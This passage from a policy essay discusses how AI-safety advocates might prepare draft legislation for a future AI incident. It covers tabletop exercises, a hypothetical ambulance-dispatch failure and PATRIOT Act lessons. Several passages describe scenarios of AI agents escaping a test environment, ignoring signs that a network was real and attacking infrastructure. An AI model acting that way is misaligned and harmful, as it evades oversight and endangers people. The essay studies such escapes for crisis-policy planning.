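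A draft also needs sponsors. In *What role do interest groups play in House committees*, a former aide to the House Natural Resources Committee compares academic research with experience on the committee. One explanation from that research is that groups work through legislators who share their concerns, because those legislators need expertise and it is very hard to get attention any other way. An AI group would ideally have one sponsor from each party, with at least one on the committee that would handle the bill. The sponsors' aides should already have marked up the text, so they can explain it without calling the group.

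Finally, somebody has to keep the drafts current. The memo recommends updating runbooks twice a year. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that British officials had produced many long plans and often failed to update them, and that institutions had lost past lessons because their staff changed often. Each draft should therefore have one named person who is responsible for it, records why its wording changed, and retires it once a legislature has passed something equivalent.

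### One ambitious proposal or a graded set?

A group can put all its effort into one demand, such as a halt to training more powerful models, or prepare several measures of increasing strength. These measures might include a duty to hand over records, a power to shut down a model, permanent inspectors inside AI companies, and a licensing system for training.

A small community can prepare proposals of different strengths, because nobody knows how bad the event will be. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticized the 2011 pandemic strategy for failing to set out responses to outbreaks of different severity, with the likely effects and side effects of each. It concluded that without that work, a government can overreact or underreact and have no way of noticing. Graded proposals also give legislators a choice, so one who considers a halt out of proportion to an accident can still vote for inspectors.

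Some people favor a single demand because they believe superintelligence would almost certainly escape human control, so all that matters is whether anybody builds it. To them, a records law achieves little, and it could do harm if legislators passed it and decided they had dealt with AI. A single demand is also easier to explain on television, and even if bargaining weakens it, the result may still be useful.

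Suppose, as an invented example, that a halt would be worth 100 points and has a 3% chance of passing if it is the only proposal, for an expected value of 3. Also offering a weaker measure might cut the halt's chance to 2%, because legislators would have an easier way to respond, but the weaker measure might have a 20% chance of passing. If the weaker measure is worth 10 points, both proposals together have an expected value of 2 + 2 = 4. If it is worth less than 5, proposing only the halt is better. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much risk the smaller measures would remove.

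For most groups, a set of measures ranging from modest to demanding seems wiser, as long as each is worth having on its own. Drafters can also link the measures. For example, a reporting law could automatically create inspectors after a second serious incident, so that stronger action follows even if legislators at first accept only the least demanding measure. Legislators may resist such triggers because they would be committing to costs they can't yet estimate.

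### People, money and credibility in reserve

A group with little access to policymakers can still prepare useful resources before a crisis. The best evidence is about legislative staff. In *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues interviewed and surveyed congressional aides and found that offices both respond to the opinions they receive and seek out stakeholders' views. After an AI accident, some aides would presumably start with people they already knew. A group can get to know aides beforehand by answering small questions that nobody else has answered for them.

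Aides also lack some information that an outside group could supply. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2022) found that senior aides systematically misjudged what constituents wanted. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information made larger errors, though this is a correlation and the groups may not have caused them. A small group can afford a reliable poll of voters in the member's district, which an aide may not have.

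Who presents a proposal also matters. In *More than Mere Access*, Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2023) gave 436 congressional staffers an imaginary request and varied who was asking, what they wanted and what evidence they offered. Staffers were more willing to use the information and recommend action when the request came from a think tank that shared their ideology. An AI group should therefore find a conservative institution and a progressive one that each accept its evidence, and let them present it to their own side.

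Staffers in the same experiment predicted that donors would get no more access than ordinary constituents. But when a political organization asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told a random selection that the visitors were donors, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often. Offices' actual behavior is better evidence than staffers' predictions, so money probably does buy access. A small group can't compete with an industry that, by gabsherm's count, has more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists. The group's reserve fund would be better spent on lawyers, polling and travel in the first weeks of a crisis, before any funder could approve a new grant. American charities can spend only a limited amount on lobbying, so some of the reserve must be money the group can legally spend on it.

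Technical experts can gain authority in a crisis. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware attack locked computers around the world, including many in Britain's health service. Wilkinson and colleagues report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, though new, could coordinate the response because people trusted its expertise. They also report that informal contacts between companies and officials helped information move. They suggest that experts can handle narrow technical crises more easily than broad ones, where political leaders have to negotiate. An AI group should know which of its experts could explain a model's records to an official within hours, and which have ties to the company involved.

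Former officials can show outsiders how to reach the people who draft policy options. gabsherm cites the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack of American government agencies became public. The government carried out about 80% of them over the next five years. But Congress created the commission, and gabsherm concedes that the laws in all of the post's examples came from relationships inside government. An outside group may do better by getting its text into the next official commission's report than by publishing another of its own.

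State, local and foreign governments are often easier to reach than the White House. CAIP, a small American advocacy group, held an exercise with Fairfax County, Virginia, on how AI could disrupt emergency services. The exercise introduced CAIP to people who would answer the phones in an emergency, though this doesn't show that it changed any policy. Allies with other concerns, such as hospitals or parents' groups, can bring members and local influence that AI researchers lack. These allies have their own funders and principles, so a small community should find out beforehand which provisions each would support or oppose.

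Of the ways to prepare, building a record of accurate warnings takes the fewest resources but has the least evidence behind it. The group should date its warnings and publish both its misses and its successes. The checklist memo warns that people who start their emergency plans for the wrong event could "poison the well" for everyone else, though its author suspects that social pressure will make most people act too late.

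### Campaigning in public or preparing quietly

In the discussion of *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning*, one commenter wanted advocates to push their policies publicly now, so that the public knows whom to turn to when a warning comes. Campaigning publicly also shows early which provisions attract opposition, and gives legislators reason to believe that voters care. A reader of the checklist memo asked whether it was already time to push. The memo's author agreed that it was a good time for advocacy, but expected at least one bigger shock and wanted a plan for that too.

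Quiet preparation protects a group's standing with both parties and gives opponents less time to organize. It also lets officials discuss awkward weaknesses in the government's plans with experts who will not publicize the conversation. But legislators then see the idea for the first time during an emergency, as happened with the American bank rescue of 2008.

Whether to advise officials privately or campaign publicly can depend on who has to agree. If an agency could adopt a measure under its current powers, a few conversations with officials who trust the group may be enough. If the measure needs 60 votes in the Senate, its supporters have to make the idea familiar first. A single organization will struggle to do both, because its campaign affects how officials hear its private advice. Several organizations can divide the work, as long as those advising privately don't have to defend everything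 the campaigners say.

### What AI crisis exercises have found

Tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined emergency, are an inexpensive way to test a plan. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, held from spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack took over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

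The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter it from further moves, for example around Taiwan. If an AI had acted alone, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could not easily do both, so they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. They also said they wanted a detailed plan, prepared before the crisis, for finding infected systems and shutting them down.

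Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and only 17 were current or former government officials, so the four exercises are better evidence of what informed people notice than of what a real cabinet would do.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a later series of sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government backing, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost the leverage it had over a single company.

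The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They relied on the developer's account of its model because they had no independent way to test it. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. A proposal that named a threshold and an independent tester would have helped with the first two problems. It would not have made that admission less embarrassing, and in a real crisis the embarrassment might delay action more than any gap in the law.

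Other groups have run similar sessions. In IST's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws on a full-day exercise held jointly with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. The organizers chose the scenario in all of these exercises, so the results are not evidence of how likely it is.

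### Do exercises improve performance?

Emergency managers have studied this question for longer. In March 2017, health services in Greater Manchester held a tabletop exercise and then a real-time one with simulated casualties. Two months later, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to attacks that year, nearly all of them in Manchester. The 36 who had attended an exercise felt better prepared by their training than the others did. On most other measures, including how clear their role was and how well they thought they had performed, the two groups gave similar answers.

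Of those who attended the real-time exercise, 86% said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 38% for the tabletop exercise. Skryabina and colleagues call their evidence "strong" and "objective", which is too generous for a survey of people's own impressions. A doctor's account in the interviews is more persuasive. On the night of the bombing, managers used a plan for distributing casualties among hospitals that was still in development, and the doctor said they would not have risked it without the results of the real-time exercise. Officials may likewise be more willing to use an unfinished AI plan if they have already seen it work in an exercise.

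Repeating an exercise seems to help too. In *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, four Swiss hospital pharmacies each did two exercises at least four months apart. They completed 69% of the expected actions the first time and 84% the second, and the time to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. The study had no comparison group, and staff may simply have become better at exercises.

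There is less evidence on tabletop exercises, the kind that AI policy groups use. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) found 13 relevant studies. Ten measured what participants thought of the exercise and ten measured what they learned, but only two measured later behavior and three measured results for patients or organizations.

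An exercise also achieves little if nobody fixes the weaknesses it reveals. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that British exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly exposed the same ones, including in testing, contact tracing and border controls. It recommends that governments publish an exercise's findings within three months and a plan naming who will do what within six months.

A small group could hold itself to the same deadlines. RAND's format takes two hours, works with ten people and requires no preparation. The group could give players its one-page draft halfway through and see whether they find the power they need in it. If they ask for something that isn't there, the draft needs another revision.

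### A hypothetical incident, from the first day to the first year

Suppose the computers that dispatch ambulances fail in three American states on a Monday morning. By evening, hospitals have linked 12 deaths to the delays. An AI policy group has four drafts ready: a duty to hand over records, a power to shut down models, explicitly including those in testing, permanent inspectors, and licenses for training models with more than a certain amount of computing power.

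| Stage | Facts to establish first | What the group releases | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Which systems failed, who is still in danger, and whether AI was involved | Experts' names, for officials, and a request that companies keep their records | Any claim about the cause, and all four drafts |
| First week | Whose model it was, who instructed it, and whether it was in a test | A page on current legal powers, questions for the company, and the records draft | The other three drafts |
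| First three months | What independent investigators confirm, and which measures would have helped | Full texts that fit the findings | Any draft that would not have helped |
| First year | Whether the new law has rules, staff and money | Comments on the rules, and a review of the group's own predictions | Claims that the investigation has disproved |

On Monday nobody knows the cause. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out that an AI emergency would probably look at first like an ordinary outage or security failure, and that AI's part might become clear only later, if ever. USDS (2026), a playbook by the US Digital Service, a federal technology team, advises crisis teams to question the problem they are given and to get accurate information to decision makers. The group's experts can help with both. The group should say publicly that the cause is unknown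 and ask every company whose software might be involved to preserve its records, a request that is reasonable whatever the cause.

Some members will want to announce the shutdown bill that night. Suppose speaking at once gains 5 points if AI turns out to be responsible and loses 4 if not, while waiting a week gains 3 points if AI is responsible and 0 otherwise. If *p* is the chance that AI is responsible, speaking at once is better only when 5*p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 3*p*, or *p* > 2/3. These numbers are invented, but the chance would rarely be that high on the first day of an unexplained outage.

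On Thursday an AI company announces that an agent it was testing had entered the dispatch network, and blames a configuration mistake. The group can now release the records draft, because investigators need the company's files. It should not accept or reject the company's explanation yet, because Anthropic changed its account of the 2026 break-ins after more than a month, and this company might also change its account. The group can ask what the agent had been told, whether the agent had evidence that the network was real, and when employees first noticed. It can also compare the company's conduct with its promises. OpenAI, for example, has pledged to slow or stop the development or deployment of systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

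By the tenth week, independent investigators confirm that the agent ignored signs that the network was real. Engineers had seen warnings in two earlier tests and told nobody outside their team. The shutdown draft now fits the event, because the agent escaped during a test. The inspection draft fits too, because an inspector could have seen the earlier warnings. The sponsors introduce both drafts with a short account of what each provision would have changed. The licensing draft is not introduced, because the agent's model used too little computing power to need a license and opponents could truthfully say that the bill would not have saved anyone.

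The group would choose differently if the findings were different. If a faulty software update was the cause, the group should hold back all four drafts and say publicly that AI was not responsible, which would do it little harm and add to its track record. If criminals had used a model that anyone could download, the records draft might still help, but having inspectors watch a company's private tests would not. If experts still disagreed after three months, the group could support only an independent investigation.

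Suppose Congress passes the shutdown power in the seventh month and rejects the inspection bill. An agency then has to write rules, hire people and get a budget, mostly after reporters have moved on. The group should send its experts to that agency instead of starting a new campaign, and publish a review of what it predicted and what it got wrong. The sponsors can reintroduce the inspection bill with the investigators' findings attached. At the next twice-yearly revision of the licensing draft, its authors have to decide whether to change the threshold, since it missed this model.

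## Could preparing for a crisis do harm?

The imaginary policy group waited for investigators before releasing its shutdown bill, and shelved its licensing bill when the facts didn't support it. Real advocates may be less patient, and officials who adopt a draft may use it in ways its authors never intended. Many provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, came from earlier proposals, and the law shows how much can go wrong with proposals prepared in advance.

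### Do crises let advocates bypass voters?

The Canadian journalist Naomi Klein describes Friedman's advice as a way to impose policies that people would otherwise resist. In *The Shock Doctrine*, she says his followers stockpile free-market ideas the way other people stockpile canned goods for a disaster. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Friedman wrote that the ruin of the city's schools was a tragedy and an opportunity. Within 19 months, privately run charter schools had almost completely replaced the public school system, while most of the city's poor residents were still living elsewhere. In a 2007 interview with Maclean's, Klein called think tanks "idea-warmers" that keep ideas ready until disaster hits, a description that also fits an AI policy group with bills drafted in advance.

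In *The Klein Doctrine*, Norberg (2008) accuses Klein of distorting Friedman. Norberg works at the Cato Institute, which shares many of Friedman's views, but some of his corrections are convincing. Friedman used "tyranny of the status quo" to mean politicians, bureaucrats and interest groups who serve themselves at voters' expense. Klein also quotes him as predicting that sudden economic changes would provoke public reactions that "facilitate the adjustment". In the original, Friedman recommends announcing the policy publicly in great detail, because informed people adjust more easily.

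Norberg also disputes Klein's claim that a full free-market program needs authoritarian conditions. On a scale of political rights from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free), the quarter of countries with the freest economies average 1.8, and the quarter with the least free economies average 4.4. This is good evidence against a general link between free markets and dictatorship. But it cannot show whether a particular reform passed while the people it affected were unable to object, which is the part of Klein's argument that matters for AI.

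Advocates can reply that a proposal published years in advance gives the public more say than one that officials improvise in a week. The history of American surveillance law partly supports them. In 2000, the law professor Peter Swire chaired a White House group on updating wiretap rules for the internet. According to *Testimony of Professor Peter P. Swire* (2005), the resulting bill contained between a third and a half of the new surveillance powers that later appeared in one part of the PATRIOT Act. It would also have given emails the same protection from wiretapping as phone calls. A House committee still found the bill too weak on privacy and approved a stricter version with only one vote against, but Congress ran out of time to pass it.

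In a calm year, open debate led to a more careful proposal. But the 2001 law left out the protection for emails, which was still missing in 2005. It also gave investigators easier access to stored voice messages, a change the Clinton administration had debated but left out of its bill.

Other powers had been proposed even earlier. In 1996 the House removed wiretapping provisions from an aviation security bill after civil liberties groups protested, according to EPIC, a privacy organization. That year, Senator Joe Biden also tried to add wiretap powers to a terrorism bill, as the Congressional Record shows. The Intercept's *2001* (2021) quotes Biden telling the Senate in October 2001 that several provisions of the PATRIOT Act were "identical or nearly identical to those I previously proposed".

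Publishing a proposal early is only a partial safeguard, because people can improve it but a crisis can undo their improvements. Drafting in private is worse. In February 2003 the Center for Public Integrity published a leaked Justice Department draft, nicknamed "Patriot II", that would have expanded surveillance further. The leak caused a public outcry. Had the draft stayed private until the next attack, legislators might have had only days to read it.

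Unlike the reforms Klein describes, stricter AI rules already have the support of many voters. When a well-funded industry blocks a measure most voters favor, a crisis can help voters get what they want. This argument is stronger for testing and reporting requirements than for a permanent halt, since polls find that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it.

### Do emergency powers outlast the emergency?

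In *Crisis and Leviathan*, the economic historian Robert Higgs argues that American government grew through a "ratchet effect". As the Independent Institute, the book's publisher, summarizes it, government expands during a war or depression and then shrinks only partway. New agencies survive, and people come to accept a larger role for government. For example, the War Finance Corporation, from the First World War, was the model for an agency that lent money during the Great Depression. Congress then widened that agency's powers in 1940 to prepare for the next war.

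Higgs does not think a crisis is enough on its own to expand government. During the depression of 1893–96, unemployment reached 18%, but President Grover Cleveland refused federal relief because he believed aid was a matter for local governments and charities.

A commenter on Econlib (2014), an economics website, objected that most crises raise government spending only temporarily, with the Great Depression as the exception. But Higgs argues in his book that spending figures miss changes in what a government is allowed to do. This argument is strong for AI, because a power to inspect computers or shut down a model costs little but could matter a great deal.

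Advocates often count on the ratchet effect, the tendency of government powers gained in a crisis to outlast it, to keep an AI inspectorate in place. They should therefore take seriously the risk that it will also preserve a power that officials abuse.

The usual safeguards are expiry dates, which end a power unless legislators renew it, and mandatory reviews. The PATRIOT Act had both at different times. Nojeim and Edgar (2005) of the American Civil Liberties Union told Congress that the act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Members of both parties complained that they had no idea what they were voting on, according to a newspaper report quoted by the Cato Institute. Because of the haste, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee insisted on expiry dates, and Congress set 16 sections to lapse at the end of 2005.

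The expiry dates did not cover what may have been the most intrusive power, the national security letter, which lets the FBI demand a person's phone, bank and credit records without asking a judge. *Institutional Failure in Surveillance Policymaking* (Bendix and Quirk, 2013) found that no member of Congress mentioned these letters in the floor debates of 2001. They were in a different part of the law from the other surveillance powers, which is probably why Congress made them permanent from the start. The FBI issued about 140,000 of them between 2003 and 2005.

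At the first major renewal, Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 sections that did have an expiry date (Yeh and Doyle, 2006, *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*). The other two were Section 215, on business records, and a section on wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. Congress extended these at least eight times (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). They lapsed for one day in June 2015 and ended in March 2020, more than 18 years after the attacks. Even then, the government could keep using them in investigations that had already begun.

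US surveillance powers, including Section 215 of the Patriot Act, expired in 2020 because legislators could not agree on a wider package of reforms, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The House had voted a week earlier to extend Section 215 for three more years. An expiry date can therefore end a power by accident, which is a risk for AI safety rules that are meant to last.

Reviews worked better while they were required. In 2006, after the press reported how often the FBI used national security letters, Congress ordered independent audits, which confirmed the press reports. Democrats let the requirement lapse in 2009, after their party won the presidency.

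Secrecy kept both safeguards from working for years. President Bush authorized bulk collection of Americans' phone and internet records on October 4, 2001, before the PATRIOT Act had passed. In 2006 a judge on the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance accepted that Section 215 allowed bulk collection of phone records, although Congress had written it for investigations of specific people. In a second paper, *Secrecy and negligence*, Bendix and Quirk show that Congress later debated renewal on false premises, even after all members had been offered classified briefings. The next expiry date, in 2015, led to new limits, but only after Edward Snowden had leaked documents in 2013.

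Swire argues that without expiry dates the Justice Department would have little reason to explain to Congress how it uses its powers. The events of 2015 support this, although the facts came from the leak rather than from the department. One American law is a narrow basis for judging expiry dates in general, but it suggests that they give legislators a chance to bargain, and that legislators can waste that chance if they do not know how officials have used a power. The White House's framework for evaluating AI models would be similarly hard to review because it is unpublished.

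How often a power must be renewed also affects how long it is likely to last. Suppose Congress renews a power nine times out of ten. Over 12 years, the power has about a 73% chance of surviving if it must be renewed every four years (0.9³), but only about 28% if it must be renewed every year (0.9¹²). Short intervals suit an exceptional power, such as an official's authority to shut down a whole data center. A duty to report incidents threatens liberty less and will probably be needed for longer, so it could be permanent, with regular reviews.

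### Might advocates come to want a disaster?

Klein reports that after the flood in New Orleans, Richard Baker, a Republican congressman, said of the city's public housing, "We couldn't do it, but God did." Biden later recalled thinking that September 11 offered "an incredible opportunity to improve our internal security". Both men saw how a disaster they had not caused could serve their aims.

Elmore's complaint about allies who hope for warning shots suggests that the same temptation exists in AI safety. Hoping harms nobody directly, but it can affect what a group does. Suppose a researcher finds a weakness in the sealed environment where a company tests its models. If the researcher reports it privately, the company fixes it and the public never hears of it, but if the researcher keeps quiet, a model may escape and prove the researcher right. None of the incidents of 2026 suggests that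 an AI safety group kept quiet about such a weakness, but doing so might well have helped its fundraising.

The best reply is that even someone who cares only about the resulting law has little reason to want a disaster. In the earlier model of policy windows, officials adopt a prepared proposal in one window out of ten. If those invented odds were right, nine disasters in ten would hurt people without producing the law. Some would lead to a worse law, as mass shootings in Republican states did from the point of view of gun control supporters.

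This defeats the argument for welcoming a disaster, but it does little to prevent exaggeration or gradual neglect. A group can sincerely oppose accidents while its donors reward it mainly for being in the news after one. The investor Marc Andreessen, a prominent critic of AI regulation, made a related charge in a 2023 essay, comparing the debate to American Prohibition, when sincere campaigners against alcohol gave cover to bootleggers who profited from the ban. He argued that people who fear AI catastrophe similarly give cover to large AI companies that want rules to keep out competitors.

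Andreessen also has money at stake, since he invests in technology companies. The risk in the comparison is still real, even if everyone involved is sincere. A group can reduce it by disclosing who funds it, promptly reporting weaknesses to the people who can fix them, and counting a prevented accident as a success when it evaluates its staff. Donors would have to agree to fund work that gets no news coverage.

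### What does an overclaim cost?

Both sides of the PATRIOT Act debate overclaimed. The Justice Department insisted that Section 215 was essential for fighting terrorism, but admitted in September 2003 that it had never used the section. According to the Washington Institute, this admission added to skepticism about the department's claims for the whole law. The American Library Association warned that agents would use the section to monitor what people read, and organized marches against it. A later review found that the FBI had obtained only 36 orders under the section in five years and had never used one to take library records.

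Exaggeration does not always backfire, and at first it did little harm to either side here. The department kept its power, and the librarians won special protections for libraries and a stricter standard of evidence for every order under the section.

The policy suffered because legislators argued about library books while the same section became the legal basis for collecting phone records in bulk. The review did not correct them, because it counted orders, and a single order can cover an enormous number of people. The librarians were right that the section was open to abuse but wrong about which records were at risk, and that error made their general warning easier to dismiss.

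A small AI group is less protected from a loss of credibility than the Justice Department, which remained powerful whether or not people believed it. Critics of the AI safety community already describe its concerns as "hand-wringing", a "hoax" or fear of "evil robots". One mistaken claim about an outage would give them a concrete example to cite for years.

Waiting for certainty about the cause of a crisis can also do harm, because people often accept the first explanation they hear. Advocates can speak early and still say that nobody knows the cause. Reporters may leave out that caveat, so advocates should publish their full statement themselves.

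### A proposal for the wrong danger

A crisis can also help pass proposals that have little to do with it. In 1999, Justice Department officials suggested letting police watch hackers inside a computer system with the owner's permission. The Clinton administration left the idea out of its 2000 bill, and Congress held no hearings on it before including it in the PATRIOT Act. Swire thought the rule was reasonable but lacked basic safeguards, such as a requirement for the owner's written permission.

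The Patriot Act renewal that Congress passed in 2006 moved further from terrorism by limiting daily purchases of certain cold medicines that people use to make methamphetamine. Some provisions of Patriot II also reappeared when Congress was drafting intelligence reforms after the official inquiry into the September 11 attacks. EFF's *Beyond Re-Animator* objected that these provisions went far beyond what the inquiry had recommended.

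Legislators often combine unrelated measures, sometimes with good results, as with the cosmetics rules in the 1938 drug law. Congress had considered those rules for years. Measures that fit a crisis poorly do the most harm when grief or fear replaces that kind of examination. Sponsors of an AI bill could reduce the problem by asking for a separate vote on every provision that would not have prevented the accident, though they would probably lose some provisions.

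Some researchers who worry about AI for other reasons also raise this objection. When the open letter of March 2023 called for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded that its focus on hypothetical future risks drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. If a chatbot gave a patient fatal advice, a law on medical chatbots would help similar patients. A group that instead used the death to promote a treaty on training superintelligence would deserve the same criticism, even if the treaty were a good idea.

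### Who gets control of AI?

A proposal that suits the danger can still concentrate too much power. A licensing system gives officials a say over which companies may build advanced models, and companies that already have lawyers and data centers will get licenses most easily. MIRI's draft treaty would put every sizable cluster of AI chips under monitoring led by the United States and China. Even with a shutdown order, the narrowest of these measures, an administration might treat a company it dislikes unfairly.

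Supporters can point out that control over AI is already concentrated in a handful of companies that voters cannot remove. A court can review a government's order, but nobody outside a company can overrule its decision to keep running a dangerous model unless a law allows it. This is a good reply for incident reporting and for shutdown orders with a quick appeal. It is much weaker for licensing and hardware controls, because the governments enforcing the limits would probably also want the most capable AI for themselves. A treaty that stopped everyone, including those governments, would avoid this problem only if outsiders could verify that the governments had stopped.

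The risk of concentrating power is the hardest objection to answer for the most ambitious proposals. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone may accept that risk as the smaller one. People who doubt this have good reason not to accept it, and a crisis that frightened legislators into agreeing would not show who is right.

### Writing safeguards into the draft

Drafters can't control who will be in office when their proposal passes, so they should write it as if their opponents will be. For example, a group drafting a power to shut down AI models should assume that its opponents will be the ones using it.

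A proposal should put its safeguards in the same clause as the power they limit. In 2001 Congress adopted surveillance powers from an earlier package but left out the package's protection for emails, which was easy because the two were separate provisions. An AI proposal could instead state that no shutdown order is valid until an appeal panel exists and an independent auditor has been appointed.

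An expiry date should cover the power wherever it appears in the law, along with any orders still in force. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* explains that some of the act's temporary provisions had permanent replacements before they were due to expire, so letting them lapse would have changed little. The auditor's job should last as long as the power does, so that a new majority cannot end the audits and keep the power. Audits should report the number of orders and how many models, companies and users each one affected.

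The draft should also make officials publish their legal interpretation of the power, even if they must keep details of an investigation secret. Bulk collection of phone records lasted so long partly because the public could read Section 215 but not how the government and the court interpreted it. For AI, a published interpretation would show whether officials thought "loss of control" included a model that merely gave answers they disliked. The same rules should apply to models the government runs or buys.

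Finally, the drafters should publish the strongest objections alongside the bill, with a record of earlier votes on similar measures, so that a legislator reading it in an emergency can see what people disputed when they had time to think. Negotiators may still remove the bill's safeguards and keep the powers it grants, so the drafters should announce in advance which deletions would make them oppose it.
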